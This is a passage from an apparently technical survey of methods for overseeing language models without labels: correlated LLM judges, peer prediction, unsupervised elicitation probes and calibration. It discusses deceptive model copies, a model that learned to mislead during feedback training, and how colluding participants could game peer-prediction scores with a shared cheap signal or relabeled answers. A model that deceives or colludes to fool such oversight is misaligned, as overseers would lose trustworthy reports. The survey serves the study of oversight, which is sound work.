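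Some assumptions are worse than independence. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. An overseer who uses one strong model's verdicts as the answer key is treating an imperfect test as perfect.

### Modeling the shared errors

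Two recent proposals for language model judges replace independence with other assumptions. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows judges' scores to depend on both an answer's quality and hidden confounders, such as its length or style. The method finds which judges' scores remain related after accounting for all the other judges, and separates a few direct links between particular judges from the broad patterns that hidden factors create. For yes/no verdicts, it then sorts the judges into three groups and solves for the groups much as we solved for three judges.

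This requires the direct links to be sparse and the three groups to be independent once quality and the confounders are fixed. Zhao and colleagues must also decide which hidden factor is quality, and by default they choose the one with the strongest shared influence on the judges. Across 12 benchmarks, their method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores, so this rule seems to work reasonably well on questions that people can check. With the three copying judges, the rule would select the source's answers, because the source is the only thing the judges share. For doubtful cases, they suggest either choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly or using a small set of human ratings. Only the human ratings could help with the copiers, because the source influences all three equally.

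Human ratings may have the same biases as the judges, however. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure this overlap. The paper models each judge's score as the sum of the item's quality, an error common to all the judges, and independent noise. An outside set of ratings, called an "anchor", contains the same quality plus an unknown multiple of the common error. If quality has variance T and the common error has variance C, the covariance between two judges' scores is T + C, so those scores alone can't show how much of the judges' agreement comes from quality.

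Two anchors make it possible to separate T from C. Let K be the covariance between two judges, M₁ and M₂ the covariances of each anchor with the judges, and P the covariance between the anchors. Then

T = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

If K = 6, M₁ = 4, M₂ = 5 and P = 4, then T = (24 − 20) / (10 − 9) = 4 and C = 2. The first anchor's covariance with the judges is T, so that anchor has none of their common error. The second anchor's covariance with them is T + C/2, so it has half as much of the common error as a judge does. If an anchor had all of it, that anchor would be no different from another judge, and the formula would fail because its denominator would be zero.

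The formula assumes that the judges have only one error in common and that it affects them all equally. If the judges also share an error that the anchors lack, a biased anchor will usually look less biased than it is. An additional bias that affects all judges and anchors equally gets counted as quality, and no test based on these covariances can detect it. Sunkavalli offers a version that compares only judges from different families, which removes errors specific to a family, but the correlations that Kohli found across developers would remain. If judges and anchors all use a scale such as 1 to 5, the anchors' share of the common error cannot be identified, however many anchors there are.

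In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the estimates were accurate to within 0.02 with 40,000 items. Sunkavalli also developed a preliminary test of whether a panel fits the model, and tried it on one panel of human raters and one of language models from six providers. Both panels failed, so the estimator has not yet been validly applied to real judges.

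## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction is a way to reward people or models for answers that nobody can check. A participant earns credit when its answer helps a third party predict another participant's answer. If two participants have looked into the same question, an honest answer from one should contain some information about the other's.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. The participant who earns the credit is the source, the one whose answer needs predicting is the target, and the third party is the expert. The source's score is

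log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

where both probabilities are the expert's. The score is positive if reading the source's answer made the expert think the target's actual answer more likely.

### Origins in product reviews

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005). Their example has two equally common kinds of product. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of the better kind and 45% of the worse kind, or 65% overall.

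Suppose a buyer has a bad experience. She now thinks the product is probably the worse kind, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If a website paid her for agreeing with the next review, she would do best to lie and report a good experience.

The score above removes this temptation. Reporting "bad" lowers the expert's probability of a good review from 65% to 54%, and reporting "good" raises it to 71%. With natural logarithms, the unhappy buyer's scores are as follows.

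| Her report | Next review is good (54% likely) | Next review is bad (46% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (honest) | −0.19 | +0.28 | +0.03 |
| Good (dishonest) | +0.09 | −0.19 | −0.04 |

She does best by reporting honestly because 54% is the correct probability given what she experienced, and a logarithmic score is highest on average when the probability is correct. This holds only if the next buyer is honest too. Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to deviate.

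Whoever runs their system needs to know figures like the 85% and 45%. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", also from 2004, avoids the need for such figures by asking each person for both an answer and a prediction of other people's answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, note that Prelec's method needed infinitely many participants to guarantee a truthful equilibrium, and that later versions work with small groups.

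One clear advantage of peer prediction over rewarding agreement is that it would not reward a model for repeating the same answer. An expert who already expects that answer makes no better predictions after seeing it again. When Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for matching its own most common answer, it learned to give nearly the same answer to every problem.

### When honesty is an equilibrium

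In the version for language models, every participant takes turns as source and target, and the experts earn a separate score for accurate probabilities. Each participant can report its private answer or transform it into another one. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of private answers is. Under this assumption, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff.

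The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another:

I(A; B) = Σ Pr(a, b) log [Pr(a, b) / (Pr(a) Pr(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers a and b. If everyone is honest, a source's expected score for a given target is exactly the mutual information between their answers. Transforming an answer can discard information but can't add any, so no set of transformations can raise the total.

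Language models don't really share a prior, so Qiu and colleagues also prove a version for differing ones. It assumes that all participants and experts draw their priors independently from the same population. With n participants and m experts, there is then a probability of at least 1 − δ that nobody can expect to gain more than ε by lying, provided that

m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

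Here |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about an answer. Suppose there are four options and nobody ever gives an option a probability below 1%, even after seeing someone else's answer. Then I₀ and L₀ are each at most about 4.6. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

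### Training and testing language models

Qiu and colleagues used much smaller groups. In their training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one copy was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards.

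The researchers first made a model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favor the one with the higher peer prediction score. This second round recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than having either the same small expert or a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly. The result is impressive for such a weak expert, but three of the four participants were honest, so there were plenty of good answers to select.

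The expert's probabilities come from an ordinary prompt containing three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then a new question with the source's answer. The researchers calculate how likely the expert is to write the target's exact answer. They repeat this without the source's answers and take the difference.

Among models that had not been trained on the score, larger versions of Llama 3.1 generally scored higher than smaller ones. Average scores also correlated with average accuracy across subjects, at 0.50. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

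Predicting whether a particular answer is correct was harder. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for peer prediction, a consistency-based method, and a model that grades answers directly.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
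| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for a good score, but that doesn't explain the negative correlations with the 7-billion-parameter expert, where answers that scored higher were more likely to be wrong. An overseer would have to know which expert to use. To find out, Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers.

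They also tested whether the score could tell honest participants from deceptive ones. They told one copy of a model to be honest and another to deceive, and the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models. The method generally did better when the participants were much larger than the expert, including when they were more than 100 times its size. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

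Their explanation is that a strong expert can mostly work out the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more. This is plausible, but the trend has exceptions. The 81% result came from a 7-billion-parameter expert and 1.5-billion-parameter participants.

### An incentive is not a measurement

The theorem describes which behavior is stable when participants respond to the reward. It doesn't show whether a finished model is honest, which is what an overseer usually wants to know. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, from the theory alone, one would expect the scores to work only for models trained on them.

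Even for models that do respond to the reward, more than one kind of behavior earns the maximum. Suppose two participants both answer yes to 50% of questions, both answer no to 30%, and disagree on the rest. If both start saying the opposite of what they mean, they will both answer no to 50% and yes to 30%. Swapping the labels rearranges the terms in the formula for mutual information without changing them, so the total is the same. The same is true of any one-to-one relabeling that everyone applies. The expert does have to predict the relabeled answers correctly, which it could learn to do from examples.

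A cleverer scoring rule can't fix this mirror-image problem. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) show in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* that a truthful mechanism that doesn't use knowledge of the prior can't always pay honest participants strictly more than participants who relabel their answers.

The score also can't rank two participants if the expert's probabilities are correct. The score for using A to predict B is then log [Pr(a, b) / (Pr(a) Pr(b))], which is also the score for using B to predict A, so an honest participant and a deceptive one would get identical scores on every question. Their scores differed in the experiments, so the difference must come from something outside the theorem, most likely errors in the expert's probabilities. This makes the results hard to extrapolate to other experts.

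Honest mistakes can score well too. In slides for a talk on their paper, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. The person who set this question for the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, got it wrong. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the target will say 3, and raises this to 80% after reading the source's argument for 3. If the target does say 3, the source earns log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29, for an honest wrong answer.

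Shared mistakes can even put the less accurate participants ahead. Take the earlier panel in which two judges copied a source that was right 70% of the time, while a third worked independently and was right 80% of the time. All three are honest if the copiers believe the source. When half the statements are true, errors follow the same pattern on true and false ones, and the expert knows that two judges agree at rate r, their expected score is

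log 2 + r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r).

The copiers agree with each other 90.5% of the time, which gives a score of 0.38. Each agrees with the independent judge 60.8% of the time, which gives a score of 0.02. Each judge's final score is the average over the other two judges, so each copier gets 0.20 and the independent judge gets 0.02, although the copiers are only 68% accurate.

A participant who knows something that nobody else knows earns nothing for reporting it if it doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. But an overseer may want this kind of information from a model that is more capable than its peers.

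*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) tested how fairly existing mechanisms reward individual participants, using simulations and real peer-grading data from students. Most mechanisms did poorly, and those that measured best were highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. So at least in that setting, mechanisms with better incentives tended to measure less well.

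Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, replaces other participants with repeated runs of one model. The method counts how many runs it takes for an answer to recur on the same question and on randomly chosen questions, then uses these counts to estimate how much information the answers contain about the question. Measuring agreement between two runs would underestimate that information. For example, if a model reports which of two equally likely values it saw and makes a random error 10% of the time, its answer contains 0.37 units of information about the value, but two answers share only 0.22. However, a model that always reported the opposite value would score as well as one that was always right.

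### Coordinating on a cheap signal

Gao and colleagues object that participants often have something easier to report than the truth. Students grading essays, for instance, can easily see an essay's length and formatting. If they all base their grades on length, they can predict one another's grades very well without reading the essays.

Gao and colleagues find this problem in any mechanism that is designed without knowledge of how participants' information is distributed and pays them only according to their reports. If a low-effort signal has the same statistical pattern as careful judgments, such a mechanism pays the same for both, even though careful judgments take more effort. There are therefore always some situations in which every participant would be better off if they all reported the low-effort signal.

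Under the log score, models can score higher by answering from an easily read signal than by answering honestly, even if honest answers take no extra effort. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes/no questions, half the correct answers are yes, and their errors are independent. They agree 82% of the time, so honest answers score 0.22 on average. If they instead answered yes whenever the question had an even number of letters, and half the questions did, they would always agree and score log 2, or 0.69. This doesn't contradict the theorem that honesty scores highest, because the theorem covers only strategies that transform participants' private answers, not strategies that use other things they can see, including the wording of the question.

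As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose checking some answers against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose a careful answer takes effort c and, when checked, earns an average of g more than a careless one. Honest effort is then a participant's best choice, whatever the others do, as long as the share of answers checked is above c/g. With c = 0.05 and g = 0.5, that threshold is 10%.

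Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, adding peer prediction to the unchecked answers doesn't reduce the number of checks needed for any of the mechanisms they examined. With fixed payments, the checks only have to make the effort worthwhile. With peer prediction, they also have to outweigh what a participant loses by leaving a group that has settled on a low-effort signal.

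The 2026 experiments only partly resolve this objection. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four Llama-3.1-8B participants with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when there was only one, but higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two members were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. A weak expert may therefore offer some protection against a deceptive majority.

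But these participants were deceptive because they were instructed to be, and they had no chance to search for a signal that would raise their scores. The training experiment offered little chance either, because it used a fixed set of answer pairs and the model could not keep trying new answers against the score. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest using large and diverse groups to defend against collusion, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution. Diversity would make a secret code harder to arrange, but wouldn't remove a cue that every participant can see in the question.

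## Eliciting truth from a model without labels

A language model may output a statement it has learned is false, for instance because people often write it. Unsupervised elicitation tries to recover what the model has learned by using its activations or predictions to label statements. These methods have no outside labels to check the results against, so they mostly look for labels that are consistent with one another.

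### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the best-known early method of this kind, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wrote each yes/no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the model's activations at the end of each version. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that the two groups no longer differed just because of their last word.

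Next, they trained a probe that turns the activations for a text x into a number p(x) between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the answer in x is right. Training minimizes the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

- consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence: [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

Here x⁺ is the "Yes" version and x⁻ the "No" version. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by giving 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalizes any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25.

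Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for favoring one answer, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested what happened when they put absurd answers before each question, such as a human life expectancy of 10 years. One model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe may have found information that the model had but didn't use in its answers, or the extra text may simply have disrupted the model, since correct answers before the question had a similar effect on it.

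The accuracy figures also depend slightly on labels. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves a loss of zero unchanged, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both assignments and reported the higher accuracy. They suggested a way to identify the false group without labels, which works only if the two groups separate true statements from false ones. If the probe puts statements A and B in opposite groups, one of them is false, so "A and B" is also false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one.

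### Other features with the same loss

Truth has the two properties that the loss measures, but so do many other things, such as the beliefs of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who correctly thought that the Moon orbits the Earth but wrongly thought that the Earth does not orbit the Sun.

| Statement | Probe that tracks truth | Probe that tracks Ptolemy's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth orbits the Sun | 1 | 0 |
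| The Earth does not orbit the Sun | 0 | 1 |
| The Moon orbits the Earth | 1 | 1 |
| The Moon does not orbit the Earth | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, the numbers for each pair add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both probes have a loss of zero. But the first is right about all four statements, and the second is right about two. Reversing each column gives two more labelings with zero loss. With 50 pairs there are 2⁵⁰ such labelings, and their accuracies range from 0% to 100%. Adding "A and B" statements wouldn't rule out Ptolemy's labeling, because his beliefs are logically consistent too. He would have rejected "the Earth orbits the Sun and the Moon orbits the Earth", so the test would only show which group of statements he rejected.

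Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that for any division of the questions into two groups, even a random one, some probe reproduces that division with the lowest possible loss. They note that the proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could reproduce the division. To find out what happens in practice, they ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

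In the first experiment, the prompts asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, with the word "Banana" added to a random half of them and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, but not all, identified the added word with 100% accuracy instead, although they differed only in their random starting values. In the second experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's.

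A third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed her identifying the topics of texts correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while still doing well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues are careful about what these probes represent. In the second experiment, for instance, a probe might only register whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, which still isn't the sentiment of the review.

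The consistency term may not contribute much to the method's success. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores consistency and simply takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most. PCA was 70.1% accurate, compared with 71.2% for the original method. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods usually give similar answers, and conclude that both pick up whatever is most prominent in the activations.

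Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that a method for finding truth without labels can find negation instead, even when no distracting words are planted in the text. The method takes pairs of statements, one true and one false, and finds the main direction of the differences dᵢ between their activations. This direction depends only on the sum of the products dᵢdᵢᵀ, which stays the same if any dᵢ changes sign, so the method doesn't need labels showing which statement in a pair is true. Whoever writes the pairs still has to know. For 45 pairs of well-known facts, the direction ranked a random true statement above a random false one 94% of the time. When Vicidomini added pairs of negated statements, the main direction aligned closely with the difference between affirmative and negated sentences (a cosine of 0.96, where 1 is perfect alignment) and hardly at all with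 truth (0.16).

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model has so few features that behave like truth that researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and all of these representations could satisfy the same consistency checks. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, instead try to remove distractions by grouping similar pairs of activations and adjusting each group separately.

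### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement, that the labels should help the model predict one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − I(D).

Here xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability that a pretrained model gives to that label after reading the other statements with their labels. The sum is the labels' mutual predictability. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both being labeled "true", and α sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions. Without I(D), a useless labeling with every statement marked "true" could score best, because its labels are very easy to predict.

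Mutual predictability can favor one set of labels over another when both are logically consistent. Suppose the model gives each label in the Ptolemy example a probability of 95% if the labels follow modern astronomy and 90% if they follow Ptolemy. The sums of the log probabilities are then −0.21 and −0.42, so the true labels score higher. But if the model found Ptolemy's views easier to predict, perhaps because all the statements came from a book about ancient astronomy, his labels would score higher.

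A thousand statements have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, too many to try. The algorithm starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises U and sometimes keeps one that lowers U, which helps the search escape from a bad start. The chance of keeping a change that lowers U falls over time. If the change lowers U by 5, the chance is 61% at first and less than 1% after 10,000 steps.

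Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels and measured their accuracy on new examples. TruthfulQA contains answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In GSM8K verification, the task is to judge whether solutions to school math problems are correct, and in Alpaca it is to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

| Source of labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K verification | Alpaca |
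|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | 65.5% |
| Internal coherence maximization | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search (probe only) | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |

For Alpaca, one person labeled each training example, and a majority of four people decided each test label. So the method beat noisy labels there rather than correct ones.

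Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method to train an assistant. A pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labeled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the assistant. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on math and coding. This is an impressive result for training, but the reward model's scores depend only partly on whether the responses are true.

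The method can't find a concept if nothing leads the model to use it. Wen and colleagues decided that the better of two poems would always be the one containing the word "sun". When they asked which poem was better, the labels were no more accurate than guesses.

In another test, they compared the method's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. Models did better with the method's labels, they suspect because these fit the model's own understanding of the task. This is worrying for an overseer because it suggests that the errors also follow a pattern, so checking the labels against one another might not reveal them.

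### Simpler techniques on the same tasks

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), tested which parts of the method matter. They first showed the model a few examples with random labels before each question. This closed 53–93% of the gap between the model's performance with no examples and its performance with many correctly labeled ones. Random labels carry no information about which statements are true, so the model could evidently already judge many of the statements and mainly needed to see what the task was.

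Their best simple technique uses the model's predictions from one round as examples for the next, and removes contradictions between rounds. It closed 83–100% of the gap, and 91–99% of the corresponding gap when they fine-tuned the model. It also needs much less compute than internal coherence maximization, which has to recheck all the existing labels whenever it considers a new one.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that some information about the correct labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA results. The consistency rule for that dataset, which they copied from Wen and colleagues, requires that two answers to the same question get the same label whenever their correct labels match. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If a model confidently labels Rome as wrong, the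 rule then supplies the correct labels for the other two.

They also had trouble reproducing the original method. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before it had labeled all 256 examples. As with the collapses during consistency training, an overseer without labels wouldn't know when to stop. The exact figures in the table above are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the general finding seems sound because the simpler techniques did nearly as well as correct labels on the same tasks.

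Unsupervised techniques match training on correct labels only when the training set is small. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The unsupervised techniques mostly improved less or not at all, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. The model probably learns new things from a large set of correct labels, while elicitation can only bring out what it has already learned.

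### Coherence as a prior

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the missing supervision comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set, taking the answers one at a time:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The negative of χ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who has the same model. Internal coherence maximization uses a similar quantity, in which each answer is predicted from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

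A short description is valuable because relatively few sets of answers have one, so it is less likely that one of them matches the known labels by luck. Suppose we have correct labels for N randomly chosen questions. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of a set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those N by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

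If the answers take 100 bits to describe and δ is 5%, the bound is about 10 percentage points for 10,000 labeled questions and 32 points for 1,000. For 100 labeled questions it is more than 100 points, which tells us nothing, and with no labels there is no bound. Coherence reduces the number of labels needed, but some are still necessary. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues call the whole process semi-supervised because the pretrained model has already learned from text that contains many correct answers.

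They also prove that a guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers. They consider a pretrained model the best available approximation, but warn that the method with the best worst-case guarantee isn't necessarily the best in practice. An overseer faces a further problem because people wrote most of the training text. Where most people are wrong, a model that predicts their writing well may score the wrong answer as more coherent.

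Even with perfect probabilities, the most coherent answers may not be the most accurate. In one of their examples, there is a 30% chance that someone uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise, the burgers get mustard or something else and the fries get ketchup or something else, with a 17.5% chance for each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers because it is the most likely combination. But mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries each have a 35% chance of being right, compared with 30% for each mayonnaise answer.

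### Harder tests

The tasks above suit unsupervised methods unusually well. They have about as many true statements as false ones, every question has a definite answer, and nothing seems to be more prominent to the model than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these advantages one at a time. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and compared several approaches:

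- **Prompting:** asking directly, with randomly labeled examples, or with the model's own earlier predictions as examples
- **Unsupervised probes:** contrast-consistent search, PCA and random directions
- **Easy-to-hard generalization:** training a probe on easy statements with known labels, in this case comparisons between two numbers, and hoping that it also works on harder ones

They didn't test fine-tuning, or internal coherence maximization itself, whose place the cheaper prompting method took.

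**Prominent features.** In the first test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. Canavan and colleagues added a line saying that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense changed it by less than 2.

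The results were worse with naturally occurring distractions. When the question in the prompt was whether political claims were factually correct, every method except combinations of many PCA directions produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their correctness. When the question was whether online comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method's labels matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

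**Unbalanced training data.** An overseer looking for rare misconduct may have thousands of harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. This is a problem for the probes because of the step that subtracts the averages. If the right answer to every training question is yes, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting the two averages removes much of the difference between true and false. The differences within the pairs then also add up to zero, so a linear probe can't score "Yes" higher in every pair, even when that would be correct.

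Contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse when all the math solutions in the training set were correct but, surprisingly, did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were incorrect. Canavan and colleagues then tested a more realistic task, distinguishing safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. Easy-to-hard generalization, which doesn't train on those sequences, reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

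**Questions without a definite answer.** The last test mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the math solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the variation in all the scores that came from variation among the math scores:

½ Var(math) / [½ Var(math) + ½ Var(politics) + ¼ (difference in means)²].

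This measure is 100% if every opinion gets the average math score, and 50% if the two sets of scores look the same. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60% on this measure. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), explains that some methods had learned to tell math from politics. The method that reuses the model's own predictions labeled all the liberal answers as correct.

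Canavan and colleagues tried to improve the results in two ways. They combined 128 or 256 probe directions, hoping that some would track truth, and they mixed unsupervised training with labels for easy statements. Both methods helped sometimes, but not reliably. For instance, combining PCA directions avoided the distraction of political leaning but not that of toxicity. The adjustment that Laurito and colleagues proposed made little difference on the problems with a professor's opinion.

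Unsurprisingly, easy labels help only sometimes. They rule out any feature that fails on comparisons between numbers, but a probe could classify those comparisons perfectly and still respond to politics or toxicity, which the easy statements don't contain. Easy-to-hard generalization therefore has to assume that whatever separates true from false in the easy statements also does so in the hard ones.

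The unsupervised probes' results are also better than an overseer could count on, because Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, used labels to choose which end of each probe's direction meant "true". An overseer without labels would have to guess, and a wrong guess would turn 80% accuracy into 20%.

### When the prominent labels are the true ones

These methods find a labeling that is coherent and prominent to the model. To conclude that this labeling is true, an overseer has to assume that no other coherent labeling is more prominent on the questions at hand. (Whether the model believes it is a separate question.) The assumption is strong, because it selects one of the 2⁵⁰ labelings that consistency alone allows for 50 complement pairs. The overseer can't refute it from the labels alone, because a method that found Ptolemy's beliefs instead would return labels just as coherent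 as the true ones.

Benchmarks with answer keys test the assumption, and the high scores on GSM8K are good evidence that correctness is prominent to these models in school math. But answer keys usually exist because people could work out the answers, so on these benchmarks the truth is also what well-informed people believe. If experts are right about 99% of a benchmark's questions and 60% of the harder questions that the overseer cares about, a method that tracks expert opinion would get the same scores. Shrivastava and colleagues similarly doubt that their techniques would recover superhuman knowledge, because some prominent and consistent human beliefs are wrong.

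The best evidence on the other side comes from a task where models outperform people. Wen and colleagues tested whether people and models could tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while internal coherence maximization reached about 80%, as good as training on the correct labels. So these methods can do better than the people who would otherwise supply the labels. However, there is no popular wrong belief about who wrote a particular blog post, so the method was less likely to mistake a common belief for the truth than it would be in politics or medicine. Shrivastava and colleagues also got about 75% on this task by simply asking the model.

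An overseer can check for some distractions without labels. Following Farquhar and colleagues, the overseer could add a random opinion to each question and see whether the labels the method assigns follow it. If they do, the method isn't tracking truth on those questions. If they don't, that opinion wasn't the most prominent feature, but another distraction might be. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure of this kind could go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

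## Calibration without labels

Besides asking for answers, an overseer can ask a model how confident it is in each one. To check calibration, researchers usually sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ w_g |a_g − c_g|,

where w_g is the share of all answers that fall in group g, c_g is their average confidence, and a_g is the share of them that are right.

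Without labels, a group's accuracy a_g could be anything from 0 to 1, so a group with confidence c could be off by anything from 0 to max(c, 1 − c). Suppose the model is 90% confident in 60 of its 100 answers and 60% confident in the other 40. If 54 of the first group and 24 of the second are right, the calibration error is zero. If every answer is wrong, the error is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. The identified set for the calibration error therefore runs from 0 to 0.78.

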